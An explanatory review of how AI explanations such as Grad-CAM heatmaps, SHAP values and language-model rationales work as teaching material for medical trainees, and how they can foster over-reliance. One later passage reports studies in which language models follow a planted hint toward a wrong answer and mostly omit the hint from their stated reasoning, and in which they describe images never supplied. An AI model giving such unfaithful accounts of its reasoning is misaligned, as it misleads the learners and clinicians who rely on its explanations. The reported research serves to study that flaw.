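# AI explanations as teaching material for trainee physicians: learning outcomes and over-trust

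## What is an AI explanation, and what counts as learning from one?

An AI explanation is anything that accompanies a diagnostic model's answer and is meant to show why the model gave it. For example, a medical student in Taiwan reads a pelvic X-ray to decide whether a hip is broken. Beside the plain film is a copy with a coloured patch over one hip. The patch is a heatmap, or saliency map, which marks the part of the image that most influenced the model's diagnosis of "fracture". Engineers devised such explanations for the people who check and use medical AI. Some educators now use them to teach trainees (medical students, interns and residents), hoping that trainees who see the grounds for a diagnosis will later reach it on their own.

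The screen belongs to HipGuide, a system that Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested on fifth-year students at Chang Gung University in *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students’ interpretation of hip fracture*. Its model is a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that finds patterns in images. *Application of a deep learning algorithm for detection and visualization* (Cheng, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team built it. The network takes an X-ray, shrunk from more than 2,000 pixels wide to a grid of 512 by 512 grey values, and outputs the estimated probability of a hip fracture as a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the cut-off. The team trained it on 3,605 pelvic films labelled "fracture" or "no fracture", adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fitted the labels, without writing the signs of a fracture into the program. It classified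 91 of 100 new films correctly.

A fracture score of 0.97 alone is not much use to a learner because it doesn't show where the break is or what it looks like. An explanation is supposed to show these things, but it usually gives away the answer too. HipGuide puts a heatmap only on films that the model classes as fractured, so that stray colour on the others doesn't confuse students. A student could therefore score exactly as well as the model by checking whether there was any colour, without examining the bone. Much of the difficulty in judging these tools comes from this possibility.

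### Five kinds of explanation

Surveys classify explanation methods differently. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022) covers visual, textual, example-based and concept-based explanations of medical images. Concept-based explanations use named signs, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule. Five kinds of explanation matter most for teaching.

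Saliency maps are the most widely used kind of AI explanation in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026). They show only a location. Cheng and colleagues concede that the exact features their hip model uses are unknown, even when the heatmap sits on the fracture. The network might be responding to the alignment of the thigh bone or to swelling in the soft tissue. A student has to work out what matters in the highlighted area.

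Feature attribution suits models that use a list of facts about a patient rather than an image. The trainee sees a row of bars or numbers showing how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk. For example, an age of 82 might raise it, while a normal blood test might lower it.

Similar-case retrieval shows past images next to the current one. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, distinguish normative examples, which come from the model's predicted class, from comparative examples, which are the most similar-looking images from a different class. A student examining a suspected melanoma might see other melanomas, then a harmless mole that closely resembles one. Retrieved cases have an advantage over heatmaps because their diagnoses are already established, so their labels are normally correct even when the model is wrong about the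 new image.

A counterfactual image is the patient's own image, altered by AI to show how it would look with a different diagnosis. Aktas and colleagues give the example of a mammogram that a model rates as high-risk. The counterfactual might show a smaller or smoother lesion, changed enough for the model to rate the image low-risk. Flipping between the two images isolates the difference, which comparing images from two real patients could not do. But the altered image doesn't show a real patient, so no biopsy can confirm it.

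Text rationales are written explanations, now usually produced by a large language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4o give medical students five possible diagnoses for each written case, each with a likelihood and a brief explanation. The students could ask it follow-up questions, and half of them did. Text rationales are the closest on the list to what a human teacher offers, but they also have the loosest tie to the model's workings. Aktas and colleagues warn that such text may be a plausible account written after the fact that does not faithfully reflect how the model reached its prediction. Heatmaps and attribution bars, by contrast, are produced by a fixed calculation on the model itself.

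### Computing a Grad-CAM heatmap

The hip-fracture heatmaps come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), one of the most common ways to make a saliency map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* with photographs of cats and dogs. They wrote that once AI is far stronger than people, as in chess and Go, the goal of explanations becomes "machine teaching", in which a machine teaches a human to make better decisions.

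A convolutional network passes an image through many layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern appears in the image. Early layers respond to edges and spots. The last convolutional layer responds to larger, more meaningful patterns and still keeps their rough positions, so Grad-CAM uses that layer.

Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the network's raw score for class $c$ (here, fracture) before the network turns it into a probability. The software first computes a gradient for every cell of every map: how fast the fracture score would rise if the number in that cell went up slightly. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map, which gives the map a single weight:

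$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A large positive weight means that more of this pattern, anywhere in the picture, pushes the score towards fracture. Next the software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero. The function that does the replacing is called ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

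A toy network with two feature maps of four cells each illustrates the arithmetic. The gradients for map 1 are 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and their average, 0.5, is the map's weight. The gradients for map 2 average −0.25, so its pattern counts against a fracture. Row by row from the top left, map 1 contains 0, 8, 0 and 2, and map 2 contains 4, 0, 0 and 8. The weighted sums are −1, 4, 0 and −1. Setting the negative sums to zero leaves only the top-right cell of the heatmap hot.

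Selvaraju and colleagues keep only the positive part because negative cells probably belong to other categories in the picture, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well. The drawback for a learner is that the finished heatmap cannot show evidence against a finding, such as the unbroken bone edge that an experienced reader counts against a fracture.

The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 by 14 cells, each covering about half a percent of the image. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and blends neighbouring cells, so the student sees a smooth glow that makes the location look more precise than the calculation can support.

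### Computing Shapley values

For lists of findings, the best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the patient's findings, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for that patient and the average prediction it would give with no findings known, called the base value.

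Take an invented model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from two findings, fever and crackles in the lungs. The patient has both.

| What the model has to go on | Predicted probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base value) | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% |
| Crackles only | 30% |
| Fever and crackles | 60% |

The two findings together raised the prediction by 50 points, from 10 to 60. How much of that belongs to fever depends on the order in which the findings arrive. If fever comes first, it adds 10 points (from 10 to 20) and crackles then add 40 (from 20 to 60). If crackles come first, they add 20 points (from 10 to 30) and fever then adds 30 (from 30 to 60). The Shapley value of a finding is its average contribution over all possible orders:

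$$\phi_{\text{fever}}=\frac{10+30}{2}=20\qquad\qquad\phi_{\text{crackles}}=\frac{40+20}{2}=30$$

The trainee would see a bar of 20 points for fever and one of 30 for crackles. Together with the base value they add up to the model's 60%. The general formula, for a set $N$ of $n$ findings, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when the model has only the findings in $S$ to go on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the findings in $S$ come before finding $i$. With two findings it is one half each time, as in the example.

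Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of assigning additive credit meets three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the actual prediction. A finding missing from the input must get no credit. If the model changes so that a finding contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its credit must not fall. Exact calculation takes a lot of computing time, since ten findings already give 1,024 combinations, so software generally approximates the credit.

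Most models cannot compute the row "fever only" with the value for crackles left blank, so the software fills in values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. A common shortcut treats the findings as independent, which they rarely are in medicine, so the average includes combinations that hardly any real patient has.

The bars also leave out how findings interact, which a teacher would want to point out. In the invented case, fever adds 10 points alone and 30 points when crackles are present, but its bar shows only the average, 20. That number describes the model's arithmetic, which may not match how strongly fever really points to pneumonia.

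### Accuracy with the AI and accuracy without it

Whatever the explanation, a study of its effect on trainees has to choose what to measure. Assisted accuracy is the share of cases that a person gets right while the AI's output is visible. Unaided accuracy is the share of new cases that the person gets right with no AI. Learning is a rise in unaided accuracy after training:

$$\text{learning}=\text{unaided accuracy after}-\text{unaided accuracy before}$$

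The cases in the second test have to be new, or the trainee may remember them. A comparison group should practise without the explanations, because practice alone tends to raise scores.

Timing also matters, because an immediate test, given straight after training, cannot show whether the gain lasts. That requires a delayed test, given days, weeks or months later. Psychologists have made this distinction for decades. Soderstrom and Bjork's review *Learning versus performance* (2015) uses "performance" for what teachers can observe during training, and calls it an often unreliable sign of the lasting change that counts as learning.

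The difference between assisted and unassisted accuracy is clearest when a student copies the model's answers. Suppose a student working alone gets 75 of 100 cases right, and a model gets 90 of the same cases right. If the student adopts every one of the model's answers, the student also scores 90. Without the model, the student scores 75 again on 100 new cases of the same difficulty, so the 15-point gain in assisted accuracy involved no learning.

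A second invented student also starts at 75, but studies each explanation and sometimes overrules the model, not always correctly. This student scores 86 with the model and 81 later without it. A study that reported only assisted accuracy would rank the copier higher.

Published results have the same ambiguity. In *Artificial intelligence improves the accuracy of residents* (2021), residents diagnosed hip fractures more accurately when they used a system with heatmaps, but this is a gain in assisted accuracy. The HipGuide trial by Cheng and colleagues reports averages of 88.9% with the heatmap on screen and 84.9% a week later without it. Only the second figure is relevant to learning.

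Text rationales raise the same problem, but it is harder to notice because following a good argument feels like understanding. *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning* (2026) distinguishes "reading a good answer" from being able to generate it from incomplete information. A student who asks a chatbot for the full list of possible diagnoses before trying to frame the problem practices only reading answers.

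### Over-reliance

A trainee can also give up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one after seeing an AI's output. Over-trust is the attitude of believing a model more than its record warrants, while over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting its wrong answers. Automation bias is the general tendency to take a machine's advice without enough checking. Questionnaires can measure trust, but they are a poor guide to behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

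The most informative measure starts from the cases in which the trainee was first right and the model was wrong. The over-reliance rate is the share of those cases in which the trainee switched to the model's wrong answer:

$$\text{over-reliance rate}=\frac{\text{first right, model wrong, switched to the model's answer}}{\text{first right, model wrong}}$$

Schemmer and colleagues define the opposite measure, relative self-reliance, as the share of the same cases in which the person stays with the right answer. When there are only two possible answers, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", the over-reliance rate is one minus relative self-reliance. The researchers leave out cases where the person and the model agreed from the start, because if the person keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the model or on themselves.

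The student who copies the model has an over-reliance rate of 100%. Suppose this student would have been right alone in 6 of the 10 cases that the model gets wrong. Copying loses those 6 but corrects 21 wrong answers in the other 90 cases, for a net gain of 15 points. A student can therefore over-rely on the model completely and still be much more accurate with its help, as long as the model is usually right.

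Researchers can calculate this rate only if the trainee writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, as in a commit-first design. Without that first answer, they can only count how often people end up with the model's wrong answer, which includes people who would have made the same mistake on their own. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who could see the AI's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the AI ran in the background and physicians could not see its wrong suggestion, they still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, so physicians in the first group may have reached most of their matching diagnoses without copying the AI.

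*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) provides real counts that show how the measure works. In the study, 259 primary care physicians and medical students in Sweden diagnosed 21 pictures of eardrums, then diagnosed the same pictures again with what looked like an AI's probability scores. The researchers had made up the scores, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 pictures and a wrong one for 3. The scores came with no further explanation.

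| First answer | AI suggestion | Final answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 411 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 44 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 746 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 784 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 174 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 148 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 284 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,848 |

Participants were first right, and the suggestion wrong, in 174 + 148 = 322 cases. They ended up wrong in 174 of them, an over-reliance rate of 54%. (The task had three possible diagnoses and the table records only right and wrong, so a few of the 174 may have moved to a third answer instead of the AI's.)

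The AI doesn't account for all of that, because people also change their minds when they see a picture twice. In the table, participants abandoned a right answer in 284 of the 3,132 cases (9%) where the suggestion agreed with it. Even that figure is uncertain, because the rows with a correct suggestion add up to 78% right final answers, while Hedman and colleagues elsewhere give 83%. Still, 54% is far more than second thoughts alone could plausibly explain.

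Other researchers use the same word for different fractions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. The formula in its appendix divides the harmful switches by all cases of initial disagreement, including those where the model was right. Roemer and colleagues divide by all cases in which the AI was wrong, whether or not the student had been right beforehand. The three definitions give very different results when applied to the eardrum table.

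| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First right, AI wrong | 174 of 322 | 54% |
| All initial disagreements where one side was right | 174 of 1,852 | 9% |
| All cases with a wrong suggestion | up to 585 of 777 | up to 75% |

So the 28% over-reliance that Roemer and colleagues report among students using ChatGPT-4o does not mean that those students were half as prone to over-reliance as the Swedish participants. The figure is also based on just 8 of 29 cases. Small denominators are hard to avoid because a good model is seldom wrong, and when it is, the trainee is sometimes wrong too. Researchers can create more cases by planting wrong answers, as Hedman and colleagues did, but the planted mistakes may not resemble those a real model makes.

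### Calibration

A trainee who will practise without the AI also needs to know when to ask for help. This depends partly on calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated student who feels 80% sure of each of fifty diagnoses gets about forty of them right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He et al., 2023) uses a simple measure that asks people afterwards how many answers they got right, then subtracts the actual number. A student who guesses 85 but got 75 right is overconfident by 10.

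Roemer and colleagues use the over–under index, which works on confidence ratings for each case:

$$\text{over–under index}=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

The index is confidence minus accuracy, each measured from 0 to 1, so zero is a perfect match and a positive value means overconfidence. The control group, which used ordinary reference sources, rated its confidence at 6.1 out of 10 on average and got 32% of diagnoses right. Its index was 0.28. The students with the language model had an index of 0.06 before they used it and −0.07 afterwards.

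The students with the AI look almost perfectly calibrated on that index. Before they used the model, they were more often right on the cases they felt surer about, but Roemer and colleagues found no such link afterwards. With 34 students and three cases each, the estimate is too imprecise to prove that the link had disappeared. The index can miss such a change because it compares only averages. A student who feels 75% sure of every diagnosis and is right in 75 of 100 scores a perfect zero, even though their confidence doesn't help them tell which 25 to check again.

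## Do the explanations point at what a trainee should look at?

The part of an image that drove a model's answer may not be the sign that a trainee needs to learn. On hip films the two mostly coincide, and HipGuide's heatmaps covered 95.9% of the fracture sites. But a broken hip is a fairly large target in a predictable place. For many other findings, the heatmap is too coarse to show the sign or highlights a different area. Written rationales have similar faults.

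*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations, which are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect, such as a heat map that highlights the tumour. It is faithful if it reflects the calculation the model performed. Developers looking for faults need faithful maps, especially when the model has learned something wrong. A student needs a map that highlights the right sign, but usually can't judge whether it does because they are still learning to recognise that sign.

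### The size of a heatmap cell

DenseNet-121, a common image-reading network, halves the width of its input five times before the last layer, so each cell of the final grid stands for 32 by 32 pixels. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, fed it X-rays 320 pixels wide and got a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Many networks take images of only 224 pixels. On a chest film 40 cm wide, that gives

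$$\frac{224}{32}=7\text{ cells across},\qquad \frac{40\text{ cm}}{7}\approx 5.7\text{ cm per cell}$$

Grad-CAM computes one number for each of these squares. A lung nodule 2 cm across would fill about a tenth of one square, and the edge of a collapsed lung is a line thinner than a millimetre. The network itself works from finer detail than the map shows, since each pixel of the shrunken film covers about 1.8 mm. A larger input of 512 pixels would shrink the squares to 2.5 cm.

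### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' marks

The best-known test of whether heatmaps fall in the right place appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta led the work, which compared seven saliency methods with human experts on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding on films from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then marked the same films, to show how closely one expert matches another. The team scored the heatmaps and the second group of radiologists in two ways:

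$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside either outline}}\qquad\qquad \text{hit rate}=\frac{\text{cases where the peak lies inside the reference outline}}{\text{all cases}}$$

A coarse heatmap gets a very low overlap score even when it highlights the right area. For the 2 cm nodule, a map that highlighted exactly the right 5.7 cm square would score only about 0.1. Coarseness affects the hit rate less because that measure uses only the hottest point of the map, or the single point that a radiologist chose.

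Grad-CAM did best overall of the seven methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% lower. The gaps were widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Maps did worse on small and irregular shapes, as expected from the cell size. Even for tubes, pacemakers and other devices, which the model recognised almost perfectly, the map's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

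Newer methods have narrowed the gap without closing it. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, built a network that cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, classifies each square separately and averages the 64 scores. Its heatmap simply displays those scores, so it shows exactly how much each square contributed. They tested it on the images from the 2022 benchmark, next to Grad-CAM on a conventional network. These are the hit rates for five of the ten findings, with the mean for all ten:

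| Finding | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 38% | 27% | 97% |
| Fluid around the lung | 31% | 37% | 72% |
| Lung lesion | 22% | 56% | 85% |
| Collapsed lung | 20% | 79% | 100% |
| Consolidation | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Mean of all ten | 38% | 49% | 81% |

The row for collapsed lung is based on very few films, and its margins of error run from 0 to 50% for Grad-CAM and from 50 to 100% for MedicalPatchNet, so the mean is more informative. On average, even a map that reports each square's contribution exactly missed the radiologists' outline about half the time. Better explanation methods alone won't fix this, because part of the problem is what the networks use to make their predictions.

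An explanation can miss the area radiologists marked without being wrong. Wienholt and colleagues point out that for an enlarged heart, radiologists mark the whole heart, while a network may respond only to its edges, which is a reasonable way to judge size. Radiologists also disagree among themselves, as the row for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) shows.

Chapagai and colleagues extended the comparison to other hospitals. They trained two networks at one American centre and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. DenseNet-121's map hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the training hospital. That is far above the figure in the table, though this study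 used a different network and reference boxes instead of outlines. The rate for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi was 5%. Because results vary with the finding, the network and the hospital, a teacher can't rely on one overall figure for heatmaps.

Few developers check how good their explanations are. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey that found 179 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021 that included explanations. Only one of those studies formally measured the quality of the explanations.

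### Scrambling the model

A heatmap can highlight a sensible area of an image and still have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputing the saliency map at each stage. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that depended on that learning should change. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which removes the real link between images and labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

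Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces much sharper pictures, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed however many layers the team scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. On an X-ray, such a map would sharply trace ribs and bone margins whether or not the model had learned to detect fractures, and a student could easily mistake the sharp outlines for a sign of expertise.

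*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the test proves. Its experiments used composite images in which only one of several objects determined the label. In these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced different maps for the trained network than for a random one. The test's result therefore depends partly on the task.

Grad-CAM has also passed the randomisation test on medical images. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the last layer of DenseNet-121, the correlation between old and new maps fell to 0.03. But this shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. A harder test keeps just the highlighted part of an image and checks how much of the model's prediction comes back. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on chest X-rays, while a random selection of pixels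 scored 0.683. One reason to doubt this measure is that pixels scattered at random may preserve a rough version of the whole film. The paper advises caution because the measure contradicts the visual impression that Grad-CAM's maps were among the more focused, but that is a weaker reason, since such tests are supposed to check visual impressions.

Nor is a faithful heatmap a second opinion on the diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues explain that in networks such as DenseNet-121, which average their last feature maps and apply one weighted sum, the cells of the map add up to the score itself. In the notation used earlier for Grad-CAM, before the step that removes negative values,

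$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}=y^c-b^c$$

where $b^c$ is a fixed constant. The map is the score spread out over the picture, so a confident mistake produces a strong glow too.

They then tested whether highlighting outside the chest could identify wrong positive calls. At the training hospital, the share of the highlighting inside the chest separated correct from wrong calls no better than chance (0.484, where 0.5 is chance), while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi, the highlighting did better than chance (0.618), but confidence was still better (0.685). The study measured only whether the highlighting lay within the chest, which is a crude standard, but it does show that a beginner's obvious check, whether the highlighting is over the lungs, would catch few errors. This matters because between 47% and 66% of the positive calls were wrong by the hospitals' labels.

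### Shortcuts

A network trained only on images and labels will use any feature that predicts the label. When that feature has nothing to do with the disease, researchers call this shortcut learning. Wienholt and colleagues cite a pneumonia model that sometimes relied on the small metal "L" or "R" that radiographers place on a film to mark the patient's side. Hospitals use different markers and treat different mixes of patients, so a marker's style can indicate which hospital a film came from and therefore how likely pneumonia is.

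The heatmap for such a film would highlight a letter near the shoulder. An experienced radiologist would see at once that the model was wrong. A student would learn nothing about pneumonia from it, and a beginner might start looking for disease near the shoulder.

Chest drains are a more dangerous shortcut because they lie in the right part of the body. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so many training films labelled "collapsed lung" contain one. Wienholt and colleagues show a film in which a model wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, and all four explanation methods they tried pointed to the drain. A student who learned from such maps would associate the diagnosis with its treatment, and would be least prepared for the patient who most needs help, one with a collapsed lung and no drain yet. The coarse grid makes this worse because a glow 6 cm wide over the side of the chest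 could cover both the drain and the edge of the lung.

When a heatmap highlights an area away from the disease, the model may be using relevant evidence rather than a shortcut. In images of skin lesions, for example, attention to sun-damaged skin in the background proved medically valid.

Wienholt and colleagues use an imaginary case to explain why hit rates cannot show which explanation method is best. In it, every film with a fracture carries an "R", every other film carries an "L", and the model relies only on these letters. A method that faithfully highlights the letters would never hit a fracture, while one that highlights bones at random would sometimes hit one and so score higher. The faithful method is better for auditing the model, but neither method is useful for teaching fractures.

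Some shortcuts don't show up on the map. If a model responds to the contrast or texture that one manufacturer's software gives the whole film, every region contributes about equally, so the map can't isolate the cause.

### Normal films and missing reasons

Much of a trainee's work is deciding that a film is normal, and heatmaps offer little help with it. HipGuide leaves normal films blank, and Grad-CAM discards evidence against a finding. Heatmaps also explain little when the sign is something missing, such as the fine markings of normal lung tissue beyond the edge of a collapsed lung. A patch of colour there doesn't show a student that the missing markings are the clue. MedicalPatchNet does better in one respect, because it marks in blue the squares that count against a diagnosis.

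Like other heatmaps, though, its maps show only a location. If a heatmap highlights the bottom corner of a lung, the student has to guess whether the relevant feature is the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, the whiteness above it or the ribs behind. A teacher would explain that this normally sharp angle has become blunt, which suggests fluid.

### Written reasons

Language models can explain their answers in words, but the explanation may not describe what produced the answer. Researchers test this by changing the case and asking again. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced, on 100 medical exam questions. Each model had to list its reasoning steps and quote the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out the quoted words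 for one step at a time. The answer changed for only about 10% of steps.

The other 90% of the steps may still matter. If a patient has fever, cough and crackles in the lungs, a good doctor would still diagnose pneumonia without hearing about the cough, even though the cough supports the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

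Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time (21% for correct answers and 40% for wrong ones). They infer that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Chance could explain at least some of the gap, because these models sometimes change their answer when given the identical question twice, and uncertain answers are more likely both to be wrong and to change by chance. The more useful result for teachers is that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts. A student who asked two of them would often get the same diagnosis with different explanations of how to reach it.

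Afolabi and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding a line to the prompt stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half. So an explanation can give medical reasons for an answer that the model chose because of the hint. The same may happen when a student types in a mistaken hunch along with the case, although the experiment tested flat statements, not hunches.

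A rationale about an image may describe something that isn't there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked 200 times about each of five kinds of missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it called the image normal. A student whose X-ray failed to upload could therefore receive a detailed explanation of a tumour without the model having seen any image.

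The team also trained a small text-only model on a public set of chest X-ray questions with the films removed. On new questions from the same set, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average by using patterns in the wording, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A high score and a fluent explanation therefore don't prove that a model used the film. *X-Ragent* (2026) reports the same weakness in current models that combine images and text, describing them as poor at using localised evidence in chest X-rays and prone to plausible diagnoses that the film does not support.

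### Good enough for teaching?

A teacher could fairly reply that students are there to learn medicine, not how a network works. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that an answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it. This is a serious defect for an auditor, but it may not matter for a class as long as an expert has checked the reasoning against the case and the medicine is right.

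Instructors can also screen heatmaps, because teaching files contain cases with known diagnoses, and discard every map that misses the sign. To end up with 100 usable films, an instructor would have to check about 104 at HipGuide's hit rate of 95.9%, but about 266 at the 38% that Grad-CAM averaged in Wienholt and colleagues' test. The remaining films would also over-represent large, obvious findings, because maps tend to miss the small and irregular ones that students also find hard.

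Developers can instead retrain the model to give better explanations. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded a model for locating regions accurately and describing the right finding in each. Checking the reasoning and the final report together worked substantially better than checking either alone. When the training did not tie each location to its finding, the model took the shortcut of writing identical findings for different regions.

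Both remedies depend on experts who know where the sign is. If a radiologist has already outlined it, the instructor could show students that outline, which is sharper than a heatmap and comes from someone who can explain why the sign matters. Curated maps make the most sense for findings like hip fractures, where the model's maps are nearly always right and checking them takes less time than drawing outlines by hand.

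## Do trainees diagnose better once the AI is taken away?

A heatmap can mark the right spot without teaching a student anything. Testing students without the AI would show whether they had learned, but researchers have seldom done this. Shaw, Henning and Webster (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, searched the literature from 2010 to 2022 and found three studies of AI in radiology teaching, only two of which tested students afterwards without the AI.

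In the other study, trainees reading brain MRI scans reached the right diagnosis in 55% of cases with an AI system and 30% without it. Specialists did not improve, and Shaw and colleagues read the difference as a sign of educational value. But the study shows only that trainees were more accurate while using the AI. It did not test what they could do alone afterwards.

The rheumatology trial by Roemer and colleagues also ended, after three cases, without testing how students diagnosed once the chatbot was taken away. Medical students using ChatGPT-4o got 77.5% of their first-choice diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students using ordinary reference sources. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the ChatGPT group and none of the control group got the diagnosis right. The ChatGPT group also did better than the model working alone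 (71.6%), so they did more than copy its answers.

### The hip-fracture trial

Cheng and colleagues tested students without the AI after training. They recruited 34 volunteers, all fifth-year medical students, and showed them how to read a pelvic X-ray and what a broken hip looks like. Each student then classified 100 films unaided, and a coin toss decided who would train with HipGuide. A week later, the AI group read another 100 films with HipGuide's heatmaps, while the control group had no session. Two weeks after the first test, both groups read 100 new films without help. Four students dropped out, which left 15 in each group.

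| Average accuracy | HipGuide group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First test, unaided | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| One week later, with heatmaps | 88.9% | no session |
| Two weeks later, unaided | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Gain from first to last test | 9.2 points | 2.8 points |

The HipGuide group gained 6.4 points more than the control group (p = 0.042). If the two kinds of training worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The final scores differed by almost the same amount, 6.3 points, but that difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.141).

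The two p-values are compatible. Some students were much better than others from the start, which makes final scores noisy, and subtracting each student's first score removes much of that noise. Cheng and colleagues had also made the gain their main outcome, so 0.042 is the better p-value to rely on. The estimate is still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the extra gain, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.3 to 12.5 points.

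A bigger problem is that the HipGuide group read 300 films in all and the control group only 200. Dao, Harmouch and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Chest X-Ray Disease Prediction System*, point out that the extra 100 films might have produced the improvement even without AI. The control group gained 2.8 points after reading one set of films. If a second set had added another 2.8, practice would account for 5.6 of the 9.2 points and leave 3.6 for the heatmaps. That is only a guess, since nobody knows how much a second set would have helped. The HipGuide students had also practised more recently, one week before the final test instead of two.

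The trial also can't separate the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the diagnosis that came with it. In the middle session, students could tell HipGuide's diagnosis of every film from whether it showed any colour, and that diagnosis was right about nine times in ten. A plain label, "fracture" or "normal", might have taught them as much. The students improved by 9.1 points on fractured hips and 9.3 on normal ones, although a correctly classified normal film has no heatmap to learn from. The heatmaps may still have helped, because a student who knows better what a fracture looks like will also raise fewer false alarms, but it is hard to credit the whole gain to them.

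### Checking the published figures

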